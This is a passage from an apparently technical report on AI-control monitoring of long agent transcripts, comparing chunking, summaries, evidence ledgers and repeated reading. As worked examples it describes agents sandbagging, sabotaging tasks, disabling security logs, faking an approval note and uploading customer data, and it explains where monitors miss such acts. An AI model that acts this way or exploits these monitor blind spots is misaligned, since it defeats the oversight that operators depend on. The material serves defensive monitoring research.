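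| Rare or common harm at equal length | d′ falls by a similar amount in both | The criterion is stricter when harm is rare | No consistent change in criterion |
| Harmless work or neutral filler of equal length | Work lowers d′ more, and the difference grows | Both lower d′, and work lowers it more if it resembles the harm | Both lower d′, and work lowers it more if it resembles the harm |

The first and third comparisons test for fatigue. If fatigue isn't the cause, only the comparison of rare and common harm can show whether findings about humans still help predict what models do.

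The monitor would judge each target transcript in a fresh call, and again after judging 5, 10 or 20 other transcripts in the same context. In a third condition, the context would include those other transcripts as reading material, without verdicts. Comparing the last two conditions would separate the effect of having judged the transcripts from the effect of their length.

Temkit's experiment is the closest test so far. Overall, the shift in approvals was the same after 5 judgements as after 50, which is hard to explain by fatigue. But one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, kept drifting towards approval in a separate test of its token probabilities. The items were also far shorter than agent transcripts, so 50 of them would fill much less of a model's context than 20 agent runs.

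**Rare or common harm.** The monitor would judge the same targets after reading one of two sets of 20 transcripts of equal total length, with either 1 or 10 harmful transcripts in the set. One version of the prompt would omit the prevalence of harm, and another would include the true rate. Between them, Laubrock and Temkit tried both ways of conveying prevalence, but neither used agent transcripts.

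Mao tested a much wider range of rates, with three small models repeatedly using a software tool that failed on between 20% and 0.01% of calls. When the models had to explain each failure immediately, they wrote the most, about 28 words, at a 5% failure rate, and 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. The prompt drew attention to each failure, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have noticed rare failures unprompted.

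The tester would pad each target with either real, harmless agent work or neutral, unrelated text with the same number of tokens. Temkit tried something similar with two small models, replacing 50 earlier code reviews with 50 simple factual questions and answers. The reviews reduced "no" answers by 30 percentage points in GPT-4.1 Nano and 45 in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 5 and 18 for the factual questions. Earlier judging seems to affect the answers more than earlier conversation in general. But Temkit matched the number of turns but not tokens, and each comparison used only 21 items.

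Even at equal lengths, a larger drop in performance from padding with agent work wouldn't prove fatigue, because Hong and colleagues found that models do worse when the surrounding material resembles the right answer. The tester should also put the padding after the harmful act in some transcripts. In chat models, later text can't change how the model represented an earlier passage. So if padding after the act causes as many misses as padding before it, the main cause can't be that the monitor notices less as it reads. It is probably failing to use what it has read when it reaches its verdict.

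## Splitting a transcript into pieces

If a monitor misses harmful acts because its input is too long, the operator can cut the transcript into chunks, have the monitor score each chunk in a fresh call, and combine the scores into one verdict. This can also save computation. Splitting 500,000 tokens into 25 chunks of 20,000 reduces the number of token pairs that attention has to compare by a factor of 25. But the monitor then has 25 chances to raise a false alarm, and in each call it sees only a small part of the agent's work.

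### Choosing a chunk size

Smaller chunks reduce the effects of length but leave more of the relevant information outside each chunk. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate losses and adds a third, mistakes in combining the results. The paper proves that if the loss from length grows faster than the length, and the loss per chunk stays within a fixed limit, splitting eventually gives better results than processing the whole text at once. The proof doesn't give the length at which that happens.

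They also tested five models from 2024 on 128,000-token texts split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Splitting made little difference when a model had to look up a single value. It generally helped with summarising a text, answering questions about it, and tasks such as finding the third-largest number in a long list. It worsened results when the model had to work out which character in a script was speaking, because the clues were scattered through the dialogue.

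The right chunk size for a monitor depends on the harm it is meant to catch. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, point out that signs of trouble can appear in a single message, in a whole transcript or in a pattern across many transcripts. A command that deletes a company's backups looks suspicious in a chunk of any size, but a monitor can't tell that a closing summary omits an earlier change unless it also has information about that change.

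For question answering and summarising, the best chunk size ranged from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, depending on the model and the task. Xu and colleagues suggest finding the best size by trying each one on a few documents. With three documents per size, the size chosen this way did worse than the best size in five of six cases. With ten, it matched or nearly matched the best result in all six. An operator could roughly estimate a monitor's hit rate this way, but ten harmless transcripts are far too few to show whether it falsely flags 1% or 5% of harmless transcripts.

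Software defaults may not reflect any of this. Meridian Labs (2026) added automatic splitting to Inspect Scout, an open-source transcript scanner, in March 2026. According to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*, each segment can fill up to 80% of the model's context window, so a monitor with a million-token window would get a 500,000-token transcript in one piece. Operators can make the segments smaller by entering a smaller window.

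### Where to cut and what to repeat

Cutting a transcript at a fixed length can separate a command from its output, so that the next chunk begins with an unexplained result. The CodeArts Model Team (2026), in *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, avoids this when it splits transcripts to select training data. It sets a minimum and a maximum chunk length and cuts at the first safe point after the minimum, such as just after a tool's output or when the user gives a new instruction. If there is no safe point before the maximum, it cuts at the maximum.

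When a single command produces more output than a chunk can hold, the operator can repeat the command at the top of the next chunk. The CodeArts team measured how well agents performed after training on the selected data, so its results don't show how much safe cuts would improve a monitor's detection, though such cuts add almost no overhead.

Chunks can also overlap. Dubois and colleagues suggest that a person examining a suspicious moment read about five turns on either side. An overlap of ten messages would give a monitor at least five messages of context on each side of every message, except at the ends of the transcript. Larger overlaps take much more compute. A 500,000-token transcript splits into 25 chunks of 20,000 tokens without overlap, but 49 if each chunk overlaps the next by half.

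Overlap helps only when related events are close together. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a 1,000-token overlap gave mixed, mostly marginal benefits. The billing task in message 2 and the login change in message 96 are too far apart for any practical overlap to put them in the same short chunk.

The operator can instead repeat the task in every chunk. METR gives its monitor the first five messages of the transcript along with each chunk. With those messages, the monitor could see that the billing task had nothing to do with logins. But it would not see permission that the user gave in message 60, so it might flag a change the user had asked for. It could also miss a breach of a restriction the user added later. Repeating all the user's earlier messages would solve both problems, and those messages are short in most agent runs.

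System messages matter too, since they often contain the agent's permissions. Inspect Scout leaves them out by default and scans each chunk independently with the same prompt, so operators must add this background if they want the monitor to have it. Repeating 2,000 tokens of background in each of 25 chunks adds 50,000 tokens, or 10% of the transcript's length. With 100 chunks of 5,000 tokens, it adds 40%.

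### Combining the scores

Inspect Scout can combine results in several ways, including the highest score, the mean, the median and a majority vote. Suppose 24 chunks score 0 or 1 out of 10, and one chunk with a harmful command scores 10. Taking the highest score would catch the command, but a majority vote would pass the transcript. The mean could be about 0.9, which is lower than the mean for a harmless but slightly messy transcript in which every chunk scores 1.

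The mean is much better when weak evidence runs through the whole transcript. Suppose there are n chunks, k of them contain evidence of harm, and the monitor has the same d′ for each of those. If the scores vary independently, the d′ of the mean is

k × d′ / √n

The table shows the hit rates for 25 chunks when the operator sets each threshold to flag 1% of harmless transcripts.

| Evidence | Highest score | Mean score |
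|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence in one chunk (d′ = 4) | 74% | 6% |
| Weak evidence in all 25 chunks (d′ = 1 in each) | 21% | Over 99% |

The mean would do worse in practice because some harmless transcripts look slightly odd throughout. An operator who expects both kinds of harm could use both scores and allow each to flag 0.5% of harmless transcripts.

Another model can also combine the results. It can use the explanations as well as the scores to connect two related minor findings, provided the chunk reports mention both. This depends on what the reports are required to include. One task in the study by Xu and colleagues was to find the second-smallest number in a list. The second-smallest number in each chunk would not be enough, so their system collected the two smallest from each. Similarly, a yes-or-no verdict on each chunk may leave out what the final judge needs, so each report could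 also list the permissions, settings and data that the agent changed, with message numbers.

### The price of many chances

When the operator takes the highest score, one false alarm in any chunk flags the whole transcript. If the monitor falsely flags 1% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless transcript of 25 chunks is

1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22%

To bring the false-positive rate for the whole transcript back to 1%, the operator can allow a rate of only about 0.04% per chunk. For a monitor with a d′ of 3, in the usual model where suspicion scores vary equally among harmful and harmless cases, this stricter threshold cuts the hit rate from 75% to 36%. Restoring it to 75% would take a d′ of about 4, so splitting helps only if the shorter input raises d′ by more than about 1.

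The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of chunks, assuming that all the evidence is in one chunk and that the monitor is allowed to flag 1% of harmless transcripts.

| Chunks | Tokens in each | False positives allowed per chunk | Hits if d′ stays at 3 | d′ needed for 75% hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 1% | 75% | 3.00 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.20% | 55% | 3.55 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 0.10% | 46% | 3.76 |
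| 25 | 20,000 | 0.04% | 36% | 4.03 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.01% | 24% | 4.39 |

The first few cuts require the largest gains. Going from one chunk to five requires a gain of 0.55, while going from 25 to 100 requires only another 0.36.

The problem remains even if the monitor is allowed a higher false-positive rate. METR estimates that its staff can handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, a monitor with a d′ of 3 would catch 91% of harmful transcripts if it read them whole, but 55% if it read them in 25 chunks. The break-even gain rises to 1.2.

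Whether a monitor gains that much depends on how badly length affects it. The four guard models compared earlier lost between 0.78 and 1.07 in d′ when texts grew from 256 to 32,768 words. Splitting the longest texts into 256-word chunks would produce 128 chunks each and require a gain of about 1.45 in d′, so it would make detection worse. Larger chunks might still help.

Frontier monitors may have more to gain from splitting. In Martin and Roger's worst result, a monitor caught 5% of the firewall attacks in transcripts of about 600,000 tokens. If it flagged 2% of harmless transcripts and would have a d′ of 3 on chunks of 20,000 tokens, splitting would raise its hit rate to about 42% without more false positives.

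### When errors are correlated

A monitor's errors probably aren't independent. If an agent is testing a company's security, many harmless chunks in the same transcript may look suspicious. Suppose all the false alarms come from 5% of harmless transcripts, and the monitor flags a fifth of the chunks in those. It still flags 1% of chunks overall, but only about 5% of harmless transcripts instead of 22%. With a 1% rate per chunk, the rate per transcript could be anywhere from 1%, if the monitor flags either every chunk in a transcript or none, to 25%, if it never flags more than one.

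Correlation therefore reduces the downside of splitting compared with what the table suggests, but it also limits the benefit of extra chances to catch harm. If an agent does the same harmful thing in five chunks and the monitor doesn't recognise it as harmful, the monitor will probably miss it five times. Asking the monitor again is unlikely to help much either. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a monitor's scores varied little when it scored the same transcript repeatedly. METR tried using the share of "yes" votes from several calls as a score, and found this expensive and not meaningfully better than asking once for a score from 0 to 10.

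Operators can set the threshold without knowing how strongly the errors are correlated. They can run the chunked monitor on complete harmless transcripts, record the highest score for each and choose the threshold that flags 1% of them. They should choose separate thresholds for transcripts of different lengths. If errors were independent, for example, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless transcripts with 25 chunks would flag 0.2% of those with five and 4% of those with 100.

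The monitor's scores also have to be fine-grained enough for such a strict threshold. METR found that monitors rarely gave scores between the two extremes. If a monitor gives the top score to 0.5% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, even the strictest threshold flags about 12% of harmless 25-chunk transcripts. The operator could instead use the monitor's probability of answering "yes" as the score, or send each flagged chunk and the messages around it to a second monitor.

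### A test on METR's transcripts

METR's MALT dataset contains 10,919 agent transcripts, with labels for behaviour that could undermine an evaluation, such as sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). In most of the transcripts labelled with such behaviour, METR had instructed the agents to misbehave. Among the monitors that read transcripts in pieces, METR's best caught 78% of the sandbagging and 87% of the attempts to get a high score by cheating, at a false-positive rate of 5%. But METR didn't report how the same monitors would have done on whole transcripts.

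Researchers made that comparison in a small 2026 experiment with 553 MALT transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens, 293 of them harmless. GPT-4.1 mini scored each transcript from 0 to 100, either whole or in chunks of 20 messages. The researchers gave each chunked transcript the highest score among its chunks, and they flagged transcripts that scored above a single threshold of 50. With chunking, the monitor caught many of the transcripts it had missed when it read them whole.

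| What the agent did | Share of whole-transcript misses that chunking caught |
|---|---|
| Left a problem partly unsolved on purpose | About 93% |
| Pretended to be a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refused to do the task | About 45% |
| Sabotaged the task | Marginal gain |
| Reasoned about irrelevant aspects of the task | None (both methods missed all 53) |
| Gave up with plenty of resources left | None (both methods missed all 17) |

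The researchers suggest that chunking helped most when the evidence was concentrated in one stretch of the transcript, but they didn't measure this. Both methods gave scores near zero to the last two kinds of behaviour. Shorter inputs can't help if the monitor doesn't treat the behaviour as suspicious, so a clearer prompt or a better model would probably help more in those cases.

The chunked monitor flagged none of the 293 harmless transcripts, so all its errors were misses. This is encouraging because it shows that many chances to raise a false alarm don't always produce many false alarms. But the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, and a transcript of 500,000 tokens would give the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm than these did.

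The single threshold makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better discrimination. Taking the highest of several scores tends to raise a transcript's score, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. The monitor might have caught some of the same transcripts without splitting them if the researchers had used a lower threshold, such as 30. They also tried only one chunk size and one small model, and most categories had about 50 transcripts. The marginal gain for sabotage matters most, because sabotage is the harm operators most need to catch. METR warns that its instructed examples are often obvious, so the larger gains may not carry over to subtler behaviour.

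### Evidence spread over several chunks

Suppose a user tells an agent in chunk 4 that customer data must stay on the company's own servers. In chunk 9, the agent copies a table of customers into a temporary folder while testing a change. In chunk 17, it uploads that folder to an outside storage service that the team uses for test files. Together, these events show that the agent sent customer data outside against the user's instruction.

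Read separately, chunk 9 looks like an ordinary copy and chunk 17 looks like an ordinary upload of test files. They might score 1 and 2 out of 10. Lowering the threshold enough to catch them would also flag many harmless transcripts, which contain chunks that look exactly the same. Repeating the user's instruction in every chunk would give the monitor the rule, but it still couldn't tell that the folder in chunk 17 contained customer data.

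A monitor that read the whole transcript could connect the events, though it might miss one because the transcript is so long. The operator could also have the monitor reread everything so far at intervals, or select the relevant evidence before asking for a judgement. Otherwise, summaries have to carry information from one chunk to the next.

### Sequential summaries

With sequential summaries, the monitor reads the first chunk and writes a short summary. It then reads the second chunk along with that summary, updates the summary, and repeats the process with each later chunk. The CodeArts Model Team uses this method to score stretches of an agent's work. Agents often do something similar when their context fills up. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes an agent that summarises the relevant information at that point and then continues reading.

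In the example, a good summary would carry the instruction from chunk 4 and the copy from chunk 9 forward to chunk 17, where the monitor would read the upload in full. But the monitor has to decide that the copy is worth recording before it knows about the upload. Every update must then keep that fact in the summary. If each of the eight summaries from chunk 9 to chunk 16 has a 95% chance of keeping the fact, it reaches chunk 17 only 66% of the time.

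Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pensieve Paradigm*, trained models to read part of a document, write down the key facts and delete the original text from their context. Average accuracy on questions about long documents rose by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on model size, while the models used a quarter of the active context. This is good evidence that notes can replace a lot of raw text. But unlike a monitor, those models were given the exact question before they started reading. They could also search the document again.

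An operator can reduce the losses by having the monitor add to a list instead of rewriting a summary. The list could cover permissions, copies of sensitive data, changes to security settings and unfinished checks, each with a message number so that the monitor can look up the original message. At 200 tokens per chunk, the list would reach only 5,000 tokens after 25 chunks. It should leave out earlier suspicion scores, which could sway the monitor's later judgements.

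### Hierarchical summaries

With hierarchical summaries, a model summarises each chunk separately, and another call combines or judges the results. If each of 25 summaries is 400 tokens long, the final judge reads 10,000 tokens instead of 500,000. Each fact passes through only one summary. If each summary again has a 95% chance of keeping the relevant fact, both the copy and the upload reach the judge 90% of the time.

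That comparison may make the hierarchical method look better than it is. The model that summarises chunk 17 has no record of the copy in chunk 9, so it is less likely to mention the upload than a monitor with a running list. But the hierarchical method can summarise the chunks at the same time, and a mistake in one summary can't spread to the next.

Another layer of summaries can also combine many runs and reveal, for example, that an agent has weakened one minor setting in each. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic uses this method to monitor models that operate computers, and they present it as early research with room for improvement.

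Both kinds of summary are likely to omit small details that seem incidental to the task. A summary of the billing run might correctly say that the agent fixed the time zone in the configuration file and that all the tests passed, but leave out the login setting, so the judge would never learn about it. The summary might also repeat the agent's description of its work, which is unreliable if the agent is hiding something.

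For this reason, summaries work better alongside scores from the original chunks than in place of them. The chunk scores can catch a harmful line that a summary would omit, and the summaries can connect events that look harmless separately. The two methods have to share the permitted false positives. If the chunk scores may flag only 0.5% of harmless transcripts, the limit for each of 25 chunks falls to about 0.02%, and the hit rate at a d′ of 3 falls from 36% to about 30%. The summaries have to catch enough of the harm that is spread across chunks to make up for that loss.

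## Extracting the relevant evidence before judging it

Splitting a transcript shortens what a monitor reads in each call, but it separates related events. Another method uses one model, the extractor, to pull the relevant passages or facts from the transcript. A second model, the judge, receives only the original task and the extract, so events from opposite ends of a long run can appear side by side.

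Suppose a company asks an agent to pay its suppliers. In message 2, the user says that any payment above £2,000 needs approval from Maria, the finance manager. The agent works through invoices and emails for 240 messages. In message 58, it pays a cleaning firm £640. In message 171, it pays a printer £4,200 and adds the note "approved by Maria", although Maria never approved it. The extractor, instructed to list payments, rules about payments and evidence of approval, produces this:

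| Item | What the transcript contains | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Payments above £2,000 need Maria's approval | 2 |
| Payment | £640 to the cleaning firm | 58 |
| Payment | £4,200 to the printer | 171 |
| Approval of the £4,200 | The agent's own note; no message from Maria found | 171 |

The judge gives a high suspicion score because the second payment is over the limit and the only evidence that it was approved is the agent's own statement. A person can then open message 171 and ask Maria.

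But the judge can't correct the extractor. Without the last two rows, the table describes a harmless run.

### Better judgements from less text

Du and colleagues found that models can recite a problem from a long input and still get it wrong. They also tested a remedy, in which the model first recites the relevant information, then solves the problem in a new prompt containing only the recitation. With about 26,000 tokens of padding, this raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose with no padding, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so a shorter input can't be the only reason the method helps. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on RULER's question-answering tasks. Open models did worse with the method on RULER because they failed to retrieve the right information.

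Aether, an AI safety research group, applied the idea to detecting sabotage and called it extract-and-evaluate monitoring. It used existing transcripts of agents that solved short Python problems while pursuing a hidden side task. GPT-4.1 mini had reviewed the agents' reasoning and code, and often quoted an incriminating passage but then gave a low suspicion score. Aether gave GPT-4.1 mini's quotes, at least five per transcript, and the coding problem to a separate judge.

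At a 1% false-positive rate, the new method caught 12.0 percentage points more of the side tasks than the next-best monitor. The gain came from the subtle side tasks, which Aether defined as those that a monitor seeing only the agent's actions caught less than half the time. On the other side tasks, the new method did 0.3 points worse.

| Extractor | Judge | Gain on subtle side tasks |
|---|---|---|
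| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning | GPT-4.1 mini | 27.8 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | 38.1 points |

The last row is useful for anyone with a limited budget, because a cheap model can read the whole transcript and a stronger model can read only the quotes.

These results provide little evidence about the effect of transcript length, because the agents' outputs averaged only about 3,500 to 7,800 tokens. The judge also had a different prompt, which told it to look for departures from the coding problem and defined the scoring scale. The prompt may explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it, because detection improved much less when Aether made a single monitor look for departures from its instructions.

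In a follow-up, *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* (Arike, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers varied how much of the message log monitors saw in three environments. Monitors often did better when they saw less of the log. Extract-and-evaluate monitoring raised detection by 16.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1 mini in one environment, but gave little or no gain in other settings.

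Aether had expected long agent runs to be harder. The extractor has more odd but harmless behaviour to choose from, and the judge may lack the context that would explain it. The gains on short coding problems are therefore a reason to try the method, but not an estimate of how much it would help on a transcript of 500,000 tokens.

### The ledger for bank transfers

The monitors in *Paranoid Monitors* could barely separate harmful from harmless bank-transfer runs longer than 50,000 tokens. To address this, Yang and colleagues used a ledger, a short structured record much like the table of supplier payments. One model, given the neutral role of a log parser or data checker, read the whole transcript and filled in the ledger. A second model then used written rules to score the ledger from 1 to 5.

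To check whether the agent had paid the wrong person, the extractor had to name the role the user mentioned, the person who held that role and the person the agent paid. It then wrote "PASS" if the two people matched and "FAIL" if they didn't. Under its rules, the judge had to give a pass a 1 and a clear failure a 4 or 5.

In transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, the ledger raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's suspicion gap from about 0 to more than 1.5 for most of the four violations. All seven models got better at detecting payments from a forbidden budget, but Claude Haiku 3.5, the weakest, improved little on the more complex violations.

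A gap of 1.5 is a large improvement but can still leave many errors. If every pass scored 1 and every failure scored 4, a gap of 1.5 would mean that the extractor failed harmful transcripts 50 percentage points more often than harmless ones. For example, it could fail 60% of harmful transcripts and 10% of harmless ones, which is a d′ of about 1.5.

It is also hard to tell how much of the gain came from having two stages. The extractor still read the whole transcript, so the judge's short input can't explain why the extractor found the evidence. It more likely found the evidence because each violation had its own extraction prompt specifying what to look for. The prompt for forbidden budgets, for example, stated that the user had set a restriction. For three of the four violations, the extractor also decided whether the agent had complied, leaving the judge to turn that decision into a score.

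The ordinary monitor had only a general prompt, so a fairer comparison would give a single monitor the same specific questions. The extraction prompts also described the transcripts as synthetic and made for testing, which an operator couldn't honestly say about live transcripts.

Asking a separate question about each harm takes more compute as the list of harms grows. Twenty separate extractors would process a 500,000-token transcript twenty times, for a total of 10 million tokens. False alarms would also add up, as they do with chunks. If each extractor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, twenty independent extractors would together flag 18% of them. And a harm that nobody thought to list would have no extractor. The ledger is therefore a good check for known rules, but it can't replace a monitor that looks for anything wrong.

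### Facts that lose their meaning

The ledger's neutral wording prevented the refusals that had been common with the split transfers. But the judge sometimes gave the harmful transcripts low scores, because the neutral record didn't make clear what was wrong with the payments.

The extraction prompt for this violation called for a list of every action in a "recurring expense cluster", with recipients and amounts. Three payments of $3,100 described that way look like ordinary bills, so the judge also needs to know that the user had prohibited a single transfer of $9,500. A ledger can describe actions neutrally and still be useful if it records the rule that applies to them.

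The extractor also has to distinguish what the agent claimed from what someone confirmed. If the extractor in the supplier example shortened its last row to "Maria approved the payment", the judge would have no reason to flag the payment.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured how often models omit the fact that a claim is unverified when they condense a text. The original text stated that an action was authorised but marked the claim as unverified. Summarisers dropped that status in 10–13% of outputs. Models that compressed the text into short memory notes dropped it in 36–90%, depending on the model. When a monitor judged requests after both steps, its approval rate for risky actions rose from 0–5% to 57–81%.

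Part of this was a change in criterion. With the warning intact, the three monitors had also refused 47% to 100% of harmless requests, and afterwards they refused none. They were small open models, so a frontier monitor might handle the warning better. A better summariser kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, but the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of risky actions.

Hu recommends storing the status in a structured field attached to the claim. In a ledger, each approval could have one field for who asserted it and another for the message that confirms it. If the second field is empty, the judge can see that the approval is unconfirmed without noticing a caveat in a sentence.

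### Other ways to collect the evidence

Software can do some of the extraction without a language model. If every payment goes through the same tool, a simple program can list them all, however long the transcript is. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied 100 real coding sessions in which the user had later objected to something. They used fixed rules to group the agent's messages and tool results by task, with links to the originals. Monitors then looked for decisions that the user should check.

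As monitors, three recent models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in an average of 66.7% of sessions in the shortest third and 42.2% in the longest third. Grouping the material raised the average for the longest third to 53.0%. But a monitor can find evidence without understanding it. In a separate test on altered software, grouping raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changes from 0.464 to 0.671, while its score for explaining them stayed at 0.598.

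Other systems carry evidence forward from step to step. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, in which a model updates a security memory after each step. A judge sees only that memory and the agent's next action. In one test, ShadowMem cut the success rate of attacks spread over several tool calls from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. The attacks came from malicious users, so the result may not apply to a misaligned agent. As with sequential summaries, the model has to record a fact before its importance is clear.

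*TRACE* (Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression, unrelated to the paper of the same name on chatbot responses) analyzes a run only after it ends. A trained compressor reads the whole transcript and produces 16 lists of numbers that represent evidence of risk. The judge then reads the original transcript with those lists added at the end, so it can still use details the compressor missed.

In tests with four small models, TRACE had the best accuracy on three safety benchmarks. In a separate test of input length, its score fell from about 79% to 76% as inputs grew to more than 8,000 words, while an earlier version of ShadowMem fell from 78% to 55%. The result is promising, but 8,000 words is only about 11,000 tokens. People also can't read the compressed evidence, so a reviewer couldn't check why TRACE flagged a transcript or what it missed.

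Giving a judge both an account of what happened and the raw evidence can also make it investigate less. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared judges that inspected the files and settings an agent left behind. On 150 computer-use runs, a judge without the transcript averaged 24.1 tool calls, while one that also had the transcript averaged 12.6.

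Setia and colleagues therefore prefer to use two separate judges, one for the transcript and one for the end state, and to flag a run if either judge flags it. In two environments, the two judges together caught 94% of harms, compared with 53% for the transcript judge alone, and neither raised a false alarm. On the computer-use runs, adding the end-state judge raised the hit rate from 67% to 77%, but false alarms rose from 6 to 15 out of 86. That lowers d′ from about 1.92 to 1.68, so lowering the transcript judge's threshold might have worked just as well there.

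### Choosing a method

The best method depends on where the evidence is and whether the operator can say in advance what to look for. Xu and colleagues point out that even a better model can't make chunking work well when the task depends on connections that the chunk reports can't capture.

| Evidence | Example | Method to try first |
|---|---|---|
| In one place | A command that deletes backups | Chunks, with the user's instructions repeated |
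| Spread out, with a known rule | A payment above a limit set much earlier | Extraction into a ledger |
| Spread out, with no known pattern | Several small changes that together weaken security | Whole reading, with chunk scores as a second check |
| Something missing | A required approval that never came | Extraction against a checklist |

If the monitor does as well in tests on transcripts of the relevant length as on short ones, the simplest choice for all four is to have it read the whole transcript.

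The checklist should keep a visible blank for each step with no evidence, so that the judge notices omissions. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models found missing text much more easily when a placeholder marked the gap. A checklist made from the user's instructions would include Maria's approval, but not a precaution that nobody wrote down. The extractor may overlook an approval that is in the transcript, so software or a second model call should search for it before the judge treats the blank as suspicious.

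### Testing what the extractor misses

A low hit rate for the whole system could come from the extractor, the judge or both. To find out which, a tester can mark the messages needed to recognise each harmful act, then run the judge on two extracts of each transcript, the extractor's own and a perfect one written by hand. If the judge misses the act even with the perfect extract, the judge needs improving. If it misses the act only with the extractor's version, the extractor lost evidence the judge needed.

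The tester should count an extract as complete only if it contains everything the judge needs. For the supplier payment, that means the limit, the amount and the source of the approval. Sun and colleagues' measure would be too lenient here because it counts one correct piece of evidence as a hit. If 80 of 100 extracts are complete, the true rate is plausibly between 71% and 87%.

The extractor reads the whole transcript, so it needs the same padding tests as any other monitor, with the evidence at different positions. The tests should include harms that its prompt doesn't mention. They should also include harmless transcripts, because an extractor told to find five suspicious quotes will return five even when nothing in the transcript is suspicious. Software can confirm that each quote appears in the message cited.

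Aether's missed cases show why the extracts are worth reading. For two of the subtle side tasks, the agent often mentioned the side task in its reasoning, but the extractor left those passages out, so a better judge would not have helped. Aether suggests using several extractors. If each finds the evidence in 80% of harmful transcripts and their misses are independent, two will find it in 96%. If half of each extractor's misses are transcripts where no extractor would find the evidence, and the other misses are independent, two will find it in about 89%, and adding more extractors cannot raise the figure above 90%.

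## Timing, reminders and rotation for model monitors

Splitting and extraction reduce how much a monitor reads in one call. An operator can also leave the transcript whole and run the monitor more often, add reminders to the transcript, or bring in a second model.

### Reading again as the transcript grows

In repeated reading, the monitor stops at several points in the transcript, and at each one it reads everything so far and gives a verdict. Suppose an agent turns off a security log 230,000 tokens into a 500,000-token run. In a single reading of the full run, that action is near the middle, where Martin and Roger's monitors did worst. If the monitor instead does a reading every 50,000 tokens, one reading ends at 250,000, only 20,000 tokens after the action.

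Martin and Roger cut transcripts after each of the agent's actions and had the monitor judge each shortened version. They also tried having it judge only some of these versions, to reduce the number of calls to the monitor. Monitors caught more harmful acts when they judged the transcript more often.

They attribute the gain to recency, which is plausible. But each extra reading also gives the monitor another chance to flag the transcript, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. As with chunks, the operator should set the threshold using the highest score that each complete harmless transcript receives across all readings. The readings share most of their text, so their false alarms probably coincide more often than those of separate chunks.

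Rereading the transcript as it grows also spares the monitor only the text that comes after the act. If the agent turns off the log at 480,000 tokens, the first reading to include that act is the full one, and 480,000 tokens of other work come before it. The firewall tests with padding before the act were much like this, and monitors still missed far more than in short transcripts. Repeated reading should therefore help most with acts early or midway through a run. Splitting the transcript into chunks removes text on both sides of the act, but may also remove context the monitor needs.

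A direct comparison of the two approaches would be useful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) has a suitable design, with one monitor that sees only the current message and another that sees the whole conversation up to that message.

### What rereading costs

A monitor that rereads a 500,000-token transcript from the start every 50,000 tokens uses 50,000 + 100,000 + … + 500,000 = 2.75 million tokens over ten readings, 5.5 times as many as a single reading of the full transcript. In general, n evenly spaced readings use (n + 1)/2 times as many tokens as one full reading. The table uses the price Willison gives for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens.

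| Method | Calls | Tokens read | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript once | 1 | 500,000 | $4.00 |
| Chunks of 20,000 tokens, each with 2,000 tokens of background | 25 | 550,000 | $4.40 |
| Everything so far, every 100,000 tokens | 5 | 1.5 million | $12 |
| Everything so far, every 50,000 tokens | 10 | 2.75 million | $22 |
| Everything so far, every 20,000 tokens | 25 | 6.5 million | $52 |
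| Everything so far, after each of 500 actions | 500 | 125 million | About $1,000 |

Output tokens cost $40 per million. If the monitor writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per call, this adds $2 for 25 chunks or 8 cents for a single reading.

Storing intermediate results could make rereading much cheaper, because each reading begins with the same text as the one before and the provider doesn't have to process that text again. If stored text cost a tenth of the normal price, ten readings would cost as much as 725,000 tokens at the normal price, or 1.45 times the cost of a single pass. This works only if the prompt starts the same way each time, so anything that changes between readings has to go after the transcript.

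Some providers charge more for long prompts. In March 2026, Willison noted that Google charged a higher price for Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000 tokens and OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 above 272,000, while Anthropic charged no premium for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Chunks would stay below both thresholds, but of the 2.75 million tokens in ten readings, 2.25 million would be in prompts above Google's threshold and 2 million in prompts above OpenAI's.

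A monitor's readings of a transcript don't have to be evenly spaced. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents while they work, criticises an earlier tool for inspecting healthy and misbehaving agents equally often. An operator could use software to find payments, uploads and permission changes, and schedule a reading just after each one. A few evenly spaced readings would still be worthwhile, because the software can find only the kinds of action somebody listed.

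### General reminders and specific hints

Martin and Roger knew that their monitors could find an obvious harmful act if the transcript ended right after it. They tried to get the same effect in a single reading by following every tool call with a reminder to look for malicious actions. With 500 tool calls, a 30-token reminder adds only 15,000 tokens to the transcript, or 3%.

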